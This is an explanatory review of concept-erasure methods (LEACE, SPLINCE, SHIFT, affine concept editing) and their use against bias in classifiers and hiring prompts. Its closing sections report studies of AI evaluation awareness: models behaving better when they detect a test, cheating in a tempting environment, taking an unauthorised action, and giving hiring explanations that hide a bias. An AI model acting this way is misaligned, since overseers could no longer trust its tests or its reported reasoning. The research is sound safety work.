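Suppose, for example, that a coordinate takes only whole-number values, with an average of 0 for women and 0.3 for men. Subtracting 0.3 from every man's value makes the averages equal. But now only the women's values are whole numbers, so a simple non-linear rule can tell the two groups apart perfectly. Ordinary LEACE avoids this particular problem by applying the same edit to everyone.

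He and colleagues observed the effect in medical images. They tested a privacy method, proposed for chest X-rays, that amounts to the same subtraction. The method made a sensitive attribute easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising AUROC by between 0.066 and 0.142 over the original vectors.

### Equal overall, unequal within groups

The main result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* concerns linear classifiers, the case LEACE covers. If a concept is associated with the task, a linear edit cannot hide the concept both overall and within each task group without destroying the linear information needed for the task.

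Suppose that 80% of the men and 20% of the women in a dataset are surgeons, and that a linear score is 1 for every surgeon and 0 for everyone else. The average score is then 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. If the edit keeps surgeons one point above non-surgeons of the same gender, it must make men score 0.6 lower than women in the same occupation, although their scores were equal before the edit.

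He and colleagues prove the general case by splitting the covariance between the vectors x and the concept z. Let q be the share of the data in task group 1, c₀ and c₁ the covariances with z inside the two task groups, ρ₀ and ρ₁ the shares with the concept in each, and m₀ and m₁ their average vectors. Then

Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Linear guardedness makes the left-hand side zero. The last term is nonzero if the concept is more common in one task group and the groups still have different averages. At least one of c₀ and c₁ must then be nonzero, so a linear classifier can detect the concept inside at least one group.

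This probably explains part of the TPR gap that returned in the biographies. It would also fit the earlier result for Mean Projection, which left a gap of only 0.083 when Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed a separate gender difference for each occupation.

He and colleagues studied the problem in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The team compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which removes the linear signal of the tube separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. These are the AUROC scores on new patients:

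| Test | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made collapsed lungs much harder for a linear classifier to detect, especially in patients who had a tube. TC-LEACE avoided most of this loss and hid the tube about equally well within the diagnosis groups. However, with TC-LEACE one can still guess from a diagnosis of a collapsed lung that the patient probably has a tube. He and colleagues consider this acceptable because anyone entitled to the diagnosis could make the same guess without the vectors.

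The evidence for TC-LEACE is limited. Only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the edit for that group is based on few examples. Across 85 pairs of attributes in the face photographs, TC-LEACE helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated, and its average advantage was not statistically significant in the team's planned test.

### Keeping the task intact

Holstege and colleagues had tried to protect the task in another way. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), keeps LEACE's condition that the edited vectors have zero covariance with the concept, and adds the condition that their covariance with the task label must not change. It chooses the smallest edit that meets both conditions.

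In the two-group example, suppose the covariance with the task label is (1, 1). LEACE would change this to (0.5, 1). SPLINCE has to send (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged, so it maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). This extra condition raises the mean squared change from 1.5 to 2.0.

The team tested SPLINCE on Llama models completing sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". They wanted the models to stop using stereotypes about plumbers and nurses but keep the factual difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, each additional point on a scale of male stereotyping multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before erasure. The multiplier was 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE, where 1 would mean no effect.

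LEACE reduced the multiplier for factual gender from 15.71 to 12.14, while SPLINCE raised it to 24.27, strengthening the factual association. In Llama 3 8B, both methods weakened the association, from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLINCE and to 7.68 with LEACE.

SPLINCE sometimes fails in the middle layers of a model, and Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE. It also deletes the same directions as LEACE, so it has no advantage if one retrains a linear classifier without a penalty on large weights. The conflict that He and colleagues identified applies to SPLINCE too. Because it preserves the task signal while enforcing equal averages overall, some of the concept always stays detectable within the task groups.

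Another option is to separate the concept from the task before erasing it. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure how entangled two concepts are by erasing one with LEACE and recording how much harder the other becomes to predict. They then train a transformation of the vectors that reduces this entanglement, and apply an existing erasure method to the transformed vectors. At a similar level of leakage, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 21.89 percentage points on average.

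### Beyond linear erasure

Going beyond linear erasure means giving up the simple formula or some of its guarantees. EleutherAI derived the smallest edit that makes the averages equal when the edit can be any function of the vector, not just an affine one. But this edit still only equalizes the averages, so a non-linear classifier may be able to recover the concept.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) aim to stop every kind of classifier from predicting the concept. They train an encoder network to turn each vector x into a new vector z, and a decoder network to reconstruct x from z and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z does not need to contain it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for any statistical dependence between z and the concept.

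If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, then z contains everything in the original vector except the concept. The proof assumes that the rest of the information is also independent of the concept, which is rarely true of gender and occupation. Training also doesn't achieve exactly perfect reconstruction or full independence, so Simai and colleagues tested the edited vectors with new non-linear classifiers.

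With BERT vectors of the biographies, these classifiers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, which is near chance, and occupation with about 74%. At a similar level of gender leakage, the strongest earlier method, Obliviator, kept occupation accuracy at about 61%, even though it used occupation labels. Simai and colleagues caution that erasure does not guarantee fairness, partly because incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection.

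In 2026 the company d_model reported that AI agents, built on language models and trained on its own data, had invented erasure algorithms that beat LEACE against non-linear probes with equally small edits. This is plausible, since LEACE is optimal only among affine edits that equalise the averages and was not designed to defeat such probes. However, the announcement gives no figures, and the company has a commercial interest in showing what its agents can do, because it also builds training environments for AI agents.

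One reader of the announcement had tried related edits on ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. After the reader equalised the averages of two structural classes, the classes still differed in shape, and the model seemed to use those differences. A further edit that removed them lowered the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid by 2%.

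## Safety researchers working on gender and race data (2024–2025)

Samuel Marks, an alignment researcher, has co-written two studies that use data about gender, race and jobs. The first tests whether people can detect when a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons, and relying on gender is a convenient example of a wrong reason. The second is about hiring discrimination itself. Both remove information about gender from a language model's activations, but only the second does so by projection.

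### Nurses and professors

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used Bias in Bios, the dataset of biographies on which Ravfogel and colleagues had tested INLP. Their training set contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession coincide perfectly in this "ambiguous" set, so a classifier can label every biography correctly by learning either one. The test set is balanced, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

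The team turned Pythia-70M into a classifier by averaging its activations over each biography and training a linear layer on the averages. The classifier mostly learned gender. On the balanced set, it named the right profession 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman) 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

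INLP and LEACE could not fix this using the ambiguous set alone. Both need labels for the concept they erase, and in this set the gender labels are the same as the profession labels. If LEACE made the average vector for men equal to the average for women, it would also make the average vector for professors equal to the average for nurses. No linear classifier could then predict gender or profession better than a constant guess.

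The team's method, SHIFT (short for Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), relies on human judgement instead of gender labels. A person looks at what the classifier uses and removes whatever seems irrelevant to the job. The single numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning, so the team first trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation x as a sum of many possible directions:

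x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + error

Each vᵢ is a vector of length 1, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) measures how active it is. For Pythia-70M there are 64 times as many features as numbers in x, but training keeps most of the fᵢ(x) at zero for any one input, which tends to give each feature a narrow meaning. Human raters scored the most important features in this task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons.

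SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's error on the ambiguous set would change if each feature were zero, and list the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each listed feature, looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.
3. Set the features that the person judges irrelevant to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear layer on the ambiguous set, with those features still at zero.

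Setting a feature to zero subtracts fᵢ(x)vᵢ from the activation x. This resembles projection, which subtracts (x·vᵢ)vᵢ, but zeroing the feature leaves x unchanged whenever the feature is inactive.

The list for Pythia-70M had 67 features, and the team judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of those 55 responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. The team kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN". For Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, they removed 43 of 46 features.

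In the final version of the paper, Marks and colleagues compare SHIFT with several alternatives. These are the percentages on the balanced set, where "worst group" is the profession accuracy for whichever of the four groups does worst:

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
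| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
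| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After retraining, the SHIFT classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, even though it was trained only on male professors and female nurses. The choice of features mattered, since removing random ones had almost no effect. For Pythia, choosing features by eye worked as well as choosing them automatically using the balanced labels. For Gemma, removing the features also made the classifier worse at recognising professions, but retraining fixed this without bringing the bias back.

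The keyword method compares better with SHIFT than the Pythia results suggest. It represents each biography only by its similarity to 20 words the researchers picked, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those 20 scores. On Gemma it came within 5 points of retrained SHIFT and needed no sparse autoencoder. But its users must list the relevant concepts in advance, whereas SHIFT's users only have to recognise irrelevant ones when they see them.

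A gender score near 50% means the profession classifier's answers are no longer correlated with gender. A new probe trained on the activations might still predict gender, because SHIFT does not guarantee linear guardedness.

### A stand-in for approval

Marks explained the alignment motive in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, a post from April 2024. Developers often train models to earn the approval of human evaluators, which a model can do by behaving well or by merely looking good to them. If both kinds of model give the same answers on everything people can check, evaluators cannot tell them apart by grading those answers. Marks proposed judging such models by how they reach their answers, which he called cognition-based oversight.

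The biographies reproduce this problem on a small scale. Profession stands for what the developers want, gender stands for what evaluators happen to reward, and the training labels fit both equally well. Researchers can check whether the method worked by building a test set balanced for gender, but nobody has such a test set for a model with more knowledge than its evaluators.

Marks called SHIFT the strongest proof of concept so far for using interpretability to reduce existential risk, but he expected it to fail on the harder cases he had in mind. In one such case, one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another by whether smart people would believe them. Someone inspecting the second classifier might find a feature for "true according to smart humans", but telling it apart from a feature for "true" could be as difficult as the original problem. Marks acknowledged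 that the inspection was trivial in the case of nurses and professors, and he thought researchers should look for other cases where it might be easy. For example, it would be a warning sign if a classifier's answer depended on a feature for how smart the questioner is.

One reader doubted that SHIFT works without data that separates the two concepts, because the team interpreted the features using general text, which presumably mentions male nurses and female professors. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough, because a feature that responds only to female pronouns is easy to recognise. Those biographies could not rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when "she" is a nurse, but he considered such a feature far-fetched. He expected such ambiguities to be more serious in larger models with subtler behaviour.

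### Deleting "he" and "she"

The main criticism of the experiment is that it was too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later post on the same forum, reports a partial replication with Pythia-70M. Ten of the 55 removed features came from the embedding layer, which represents each word before the model combines it with its neighbours. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 84% and 58.5% when the other 45 were removed.

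The post then tests a method that uses no features. It deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the ambiguous biographies and trains a linear classifier on an early layer. The classifier reached 93.7%, with 89.2% in the worst group, which matches retrained SHIFT. At the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, the same deletion gave only 86.5%, so SHIFT still has an advantage there. But a developer who only wants a fair classifier could choose the early layer.

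Deleting words had worked less well for De-Arteaga and colleagues, who still found gaps between men and women across 28 occupations. Telling a nurse from a professor is probably much easier than telling a surgeon from a physician, so a classifier doing the easier task needs weak clues about gender less once the obvious ones are gone.

The post concludes only that Bias in Bios cannot show whether SHIFT is a good method. Inspecting the features is arguably the useful part of SHIFT, because it would show a developer who had not suspected gender which words to delete. For a fairer test, the post suggests concepts that no list of words can capture, such as the difference between a correct answer and a flattering one. The researchers who wrote it knew of no study that had separated such concepts.

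The biographies of nurses and professors have nevertheless become a standard test. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, applies an automated version of SHIFT to them and to Amazon reviews. An autoencoder scores well if removing a few of its features makes a biased classifier more accurate at its intended task. The automated version selects those features using a probe for the unwanted concept. This makes it easy to run but loses SHIFT's main attraction, that nobody has to label the concept.

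*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography test on three language models. Its method, CircuitLasso, trains a classifier that can use only a few sparse features. CircuitLasso matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's profession accuracy, and its gender scores stayed near 50%. This supports the original finding that removing sparse features can correct such a classifier, but the task is just as easy as before.

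In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Aaron Mueller (2025), who led the SHIFT work with Marks, removed sparse features from a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, to see whether it could lose a stereotype and still recognise the group concerned. Removing the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising which group a name suggests. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by how strongly they correlated with the group worked better. This goal differs from that of concept erasure, under which the model's remaining ability to recognise groups from names would be a failure.

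### Hiring prompts with more context

Marks had moved to Anthropic by 2025. Companies were by then selling language models to screen job applicants. Earlier studies had found that simply telling such models not to discriminate was enough to remove race and gender bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still holds when the prompt is closer to what an employer would write.

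The researchers took real résumés from people in information technology and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a statement of principles warning that favouring any race replaces one bias with another. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two groups with otherwise identical résumés.

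With these simple prompts, the average race gap was at most about 2 percentage points in all seven models. Gender gaps were mostly small, although GPT-4o already favoured women by about 4 points. Karvonen and Marks then told the models that the employer was Meta and added the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its website. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose to 6–9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reached 11.6 points in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, which favoured Black candidates by 13 points even with the long statement of principles.

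The averages also favoured women, usually by a smaller margin. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the bias, but the bias in the commercial models was about as large after they deleted that language. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced bias in the same direction, and the cause remains unknown.

Asking for a short explanation before the answer helped only in some settings. In Gemini, it reduced the race gap from 8.4 points to almost nothing. But when the prompt also limited interviews to about the top 10% of candidates, the gap returned to 7.4 points.

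The study's most direct finding for AI safety is that the models' explanations gave no sign of the bias. Some safety researchers hope to detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for references to race or gender, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. In one case the model accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable military computing skills, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

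### Moving race and gender to a midpoint

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations. They worked with four open models, because the edit requires access to a model's internals. They used affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) had developed in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* to control whether a chat model refuses a request. Nora Belrose was also first author on *LEACE*.

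Ordinary projection sets an activation's component along a direction to zero. This is harmless if zero is a typical value, but the components for both groups may be far from zero. Affine concept editing instead replaces the component with a chosen reference value. Marshall and colleagues took this value from examples in which the behaviour is absent. Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint between the two groups, because neither "male" nor "female" is the absence of the other.

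At each layer, let r₊ and r₋ be the average activations for two groups, such as prompts about White and Black candidates. Divide each entry of the difference r₊ − r₋ by that entry's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1 to get the direction u. The midpoint along u is

b = (r₊·u + r₋·u) / 2

and the edit changes every activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose u = (1, 0) and the group averages are (7, 2) and (5, 2), so b = 6. The edit turns (7.5, 3) into (6, 3), whereas ordinary projection turns it into (0, 3). Both edits give every activation the same first entry, but 0 is far from the values this model normally processes. In early trials, ordinary projection worked for two of the models but left the two Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

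Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender together, at every layer and to every word or word fragment. They calculated the directions from a separate set of artificial prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending. This is one way to avoid the problem SHIFT was designed for. Race and gender are easy to label, so researchers can find examples in other data where they do not coincide with merit. Nobody has a comparable dataset for the difference between good answers and answers that only look good.

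The edit is less exact than LEACE. Linear guardedness requires the two groups to have equal averages, but this edit equalises them only along u. Because of the division by standard deviations, u generally doesn't point along r₊ − r₋, so part of the difference remains. For example, if the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then u points along (2, 1), and after the edit the averages still differ by (−0.4, 0.8). A linear probe could therefore still detect race or gender. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to stop race and gender from influencing the decision, not to remove all information about them. They considered LEACE hard to apply here because it was designed for data with a label for every vector, and most words in a résumé have no race or gender to label.

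### Interview rates after the edit

These are the average gaps over the four instructions, in percentage points. A positive number means a gap in favour of Black or female candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap, simple prompt | Race gap, Meta prompt | Race gap after edit | Gender gap, Meta prompt | Gender gap after edit | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
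| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The edit nearly eliminated the large race gaps, and only Gemma-3 12B lost much general ability. It also worked when the résumés had no names and hinted at race only through membership of a college alumni group. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured graduates of two historically Black colleges by 7.6 points over graduates of two mainly White universities. After the edit, they favoured graduates of the mainly White universities by about 2 and 1 points respectively. The directions came from prompts that contained no college affiliations, so their success suggests that the models had inferred race from the colleges, not just prestige or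 region.

Some gaps under individual instructions are larger than the averages. With one of the four instructions, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, more than before the edit. With another, it favoured men by 3.2 points, and the two gaps partly cancel out in the average. Each interview rate is based on only about 220 applications, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

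The edit also changed how many candidates the models invited overall. Gemma-3 12B had invited 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates in the Meta setting, and after the edit it invited 67% of all candidates. Mistral's rate for all candidates after the edit was slightly lower than its earlier rate for White candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but removing a preference should bring the two rates together between their old values, and here both moved outside that range. With the simple prompts, interview rates changed by less than 2 points. A control that edits random directions, like the one in amnesic probing, would help show how much of the effect is specific to race and gender, but the study has none.

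In an appendix, Karvonen and Marks tried to use sparse features to predict which models would become biased. Models seemed to show more bias in the realistic setting when features related to race or gender had more influence on the simple decisions. They drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many ways to analyse them.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) supports their finding about the direction of the bias. It tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction had reversed between older and newer models. Only one model favoured names that suggest a White candidate, and it also favoured male names. A correction that added points for one group would have become harmful after such a reversal. An edit that moves everyone to the midpoint does not depend on which group the model prefers, although someone would have to recalculate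 its directions for each new model.

The preference for women may depend on the job advertisement. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in a Japanese context, describes pro-female scoring as widespread. But it also cites work by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT reproduced that gendered framing when it assessed candidates. Karvonen and Marks left detailed job descriptions out of their prompts, so their results do not show whether the edit would also correct bias caused by an advertisement's wording.

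## Erasing concepts tied to misaligned behaviour (2023–2026)

Karvonen and Marks could find a gender direction because prompts about men and women are easy to write. Safety researchers often care about properties that are harder to label, such as whether a model's answer to a user matches what the model represents internally as true. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues coined "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of finding out what a model represents as true when its output is unreliable.

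### Alice, Bob and hard questions

A method for this is hard to test on questions that no human can answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) therefore built models that give wrong answers researchers can check. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and make a systematic mistake when it mentions "Bob". In one task, the model judges whether a sum is right, and with "Bob" in the prompt it accepts only results whose first digit is one too high. In another, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and with "Bob" its answer depends only on whether the second sentence has a word such as "not" or "never". Kumar and colleagues had used nearly the same cue to test INLP.

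The team trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. An overseer who could check a model's answers to easy questions but not hard ones would be in a similar position. With Alice, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to predict either. This makes the training data ambiguous in the same way as the biographies of male professors and female nurses.

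The main measure is the share of a gap that the probe closes:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, 0.53, is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from the last layer, and the ceiling, 0.87, is the score of a probe trained and tested on correct labels with Alice. The best probe scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between the two. It closed 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training. Probes on the middle layers mostly predicted the correct answers, while those on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's mistakes.

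Mallen and colleagues also trained an anomaly detector using only the probe scores from Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

These models may be easier to read than a model that learned during ordinary training to mislead people. The team taught them Bob's mistakes by slightly adjusting their weights. When it retrained all the weights instead, the best probe closed 69% of the gap, down from 76%.

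The main experiments did not erase anything, because finding out what a model represents as true requires keeping that information and reading it.

### Erasing the wording of a question

Erasure came in through a related project that a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere worked on in spring 2023. They wanted to improve contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method by Burns and colleagues that looks for a truth direction without labels. CCS takes a statement and its negation, and a linear probe gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

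(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

A probe can get a perfect score on this test by detecting how a statement is worded rather than whether it is true. If it gives every affirmative statement a probability of 1 and every negated one a probability of 0, both terms are zero, even if half the affirmative statements are false.

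The team's own method, VINC-S, uses LEACE to remove linear information about which half of the pair an activation came from. The two halves then have the same average activation, so no linear score can be high for all the affirmative statements and low for all the negated ones. The team also erased information about which of several paraphrases it had used. This use of erasure is closer to the speaker-verification software that removed differences between recordings than to debiasing, because the erased concept is a nuisance that the researchers introduced themselves, and removing it should make the truth easier to find.

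After the erasure, VINC-S looks for the direction w of length 1 that makes

wᵀ(αA₁ + βA₂ + γA₃ + σA₄)w

as large as possible. The four matrices reward different properties of a truth score. A₁ rewards scores that vary widely between statements, A₂ rewards scores that agree across paraphrases, and A₃ rewards scores that move in opposite directions for a statement and its negation. A₄ uses labels, where there are any, to reward a large difference between the average true statement and the average false one. The best w is the eigenvector of the combined matrix with the largest eigenvalue, so it has an exact solution, as LEACE does. A few labelled examples are still necessary to tell which end of the direction means "true".

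The team described its experiments as largely unsuccessful. On the Alice and Bob models, averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for taking the difference between the average true and average false activations. Rewarding opposite scores for a statement and its negation, the idea behind CCS, made results worse in that comparison. The published tests varied the weights α, β, γ and σ but always kept the LEACE step, so they do not show whether erasure helped.

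Other researchers have since tried to get models to report their knowledge in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes several methods that train a decoder to interpret activations. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model, with access to the same internal states.

### Projection during fine-tuning

Erasure has a more direct role when the goal is to stop a model from learning something. Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developers intended. For example, training on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers could add better examples to the training data, but they may not know in advance which ones they need.

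In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects directions for unwanted concepts out of a model's activations during training. The training examples are unchanged, but the model has to fit them without using those directions. The researchers applied the method to emergent misalignment, where it made misaligned answers rarer, and to tasks in which a misleading cue correlates with the right answer.

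The mathematics is different from erasure in a finished model. Let g be the unwanted direction, with length 1, and h an activation. During training, the next layer receives

h′ = h − (h·g)g

If a unit in that layer computes w·h′, plain gradient descent changes w only by adding multiples of h′. Since h′ has no component along g, w·g keeps the value it had before fine-tuning. Training also doesn't push the earlier layers to change h along g, because the error depends on h only through h′, which such a change leaves the same.

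An invented example shows the effect. Let the first number in each vector be a misleading cue and the second the property that a classifier should learn. The training set has one "yes" example at (2, 1) and one "no" example at (−2, −1), and the weights start at zero. Ordinary training can only produce weights along (2, 1). A new "yes" example in which the cue points the wrong way, (−2, 1), then gets a score proportional to

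2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3

and the classifier wrongly answers "no". With the cue projected out, the training examples become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the weights can only lie along (0, 1). The new example now gets a positive score, even if one switches the projection off after training.

The method differs in its last step from INLP and LEACE, which are designed to hide a concept from whatever uses the edited vectors. Projection during training can leave the concept in the finished model and prevent only a new dependence on it. This may be better for preventing misalignment, because a model that cannot represent deception might also be worse at recognising it.

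The direction g cannot come from these two training examples, because they differ along (2, 1), and projecting that direction out would leave nothing to learn. Researchers have to find g in other data, as Karvonen and Marks did for gender, or recognise it by inspection, as the SHIFT team did.

Even a good direction may be only one of several that carry the concept. Hard debiasing left enough gender information in other directions for a classifier to recover it, and fine-tuning could likewise use any remaining direction that reduces the error. The argument about frozen weights is also only approximate in a deep network. Common training algorithms rescale each weight's update separately, which can bring back a component along g. The layers after the next one also adapt to activations that change once the projection is turned off.

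### Does the model behave well because it is a test?

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in simulated situations. If the model can detect that it is being tested, its good behaviour may be weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Developers could check this with amnesic probing, by removing the model's representation of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse.

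Researchers can attempt this by erasure or by steering, but only erasure removes the difference between tests and ordinary use along the chosen direction. Suppose activations have a component along an awareness direction g of 3 in tests and 1 in ordinary use. Steering with a strength of −2 subtracts 2g from both, leaving 1 and −1. The later layers now receive in a test what they used to receive in ordinary use, so the model may behave as it did in ordinary use. But the two components still differ by 2, and a new probe could separate them just as well as before. Erasure by projection sets both to zero. Refusal of harmful requests is another behaviour that researchers have linked to a single direction.

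*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used steering on open-weight models and also used linear probes to look for evaluation awareness in six of them, with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. The probes detected it in all six, with a best AUROC above 0.7 in each, but their results agreed only partly with what the models wrote about being tested. In the Olmo family, the awareness was already detectable in the base model, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off, while the effects of steering kept growing at every stage of training. How well a probe detects a concept is again a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour responds to it.

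Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's tests published with it, includes an experiment on "inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness". "Inhibiting" could mean either steering or projection, and it is a weaker term than "erasure" because a representation suppressed at one layer can still be recoverable at the next.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effect on behaviour so far was modest. For its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, a network that describes activations in words. An AI investigator compared these descriptions with what the model had said and done, mostly in transcripts that monitoring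 had flagged as concerning. The white-box part of the assessment describes this method as reading activations, without steering them or erasing concepts from them.

In one simulation, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, repeatedly directing the user towards a therapist and people in their life. Nobody had mentioned a test, but descriptions of the model's activations referred to a conversation under evaluation and to maximising a score. In other cases, the model seemed to recognise a test but still failed it, for instance by taking an unauthorised action. Anthropic did not consider these patterns signs of significant misalignment. They show that recognising a test need not make a model behave better. However, the activations came from an early version of the model, and a description of an activation cannot establish what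 caused the behaviour.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that, according to the card for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the awareness shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that the card includes almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. One way to estimate that would be to run the same scenarios with the representation suppressed, which would need the random-direction control from amnesic probing.

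An easier approach is to change the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment. Still, a drop that large in the newer model is a reason to worry.

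By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that all six models it covered made the right safety decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Agents performed substantially better when told what the evaluation measured, and substantially worse when told a false purpose.

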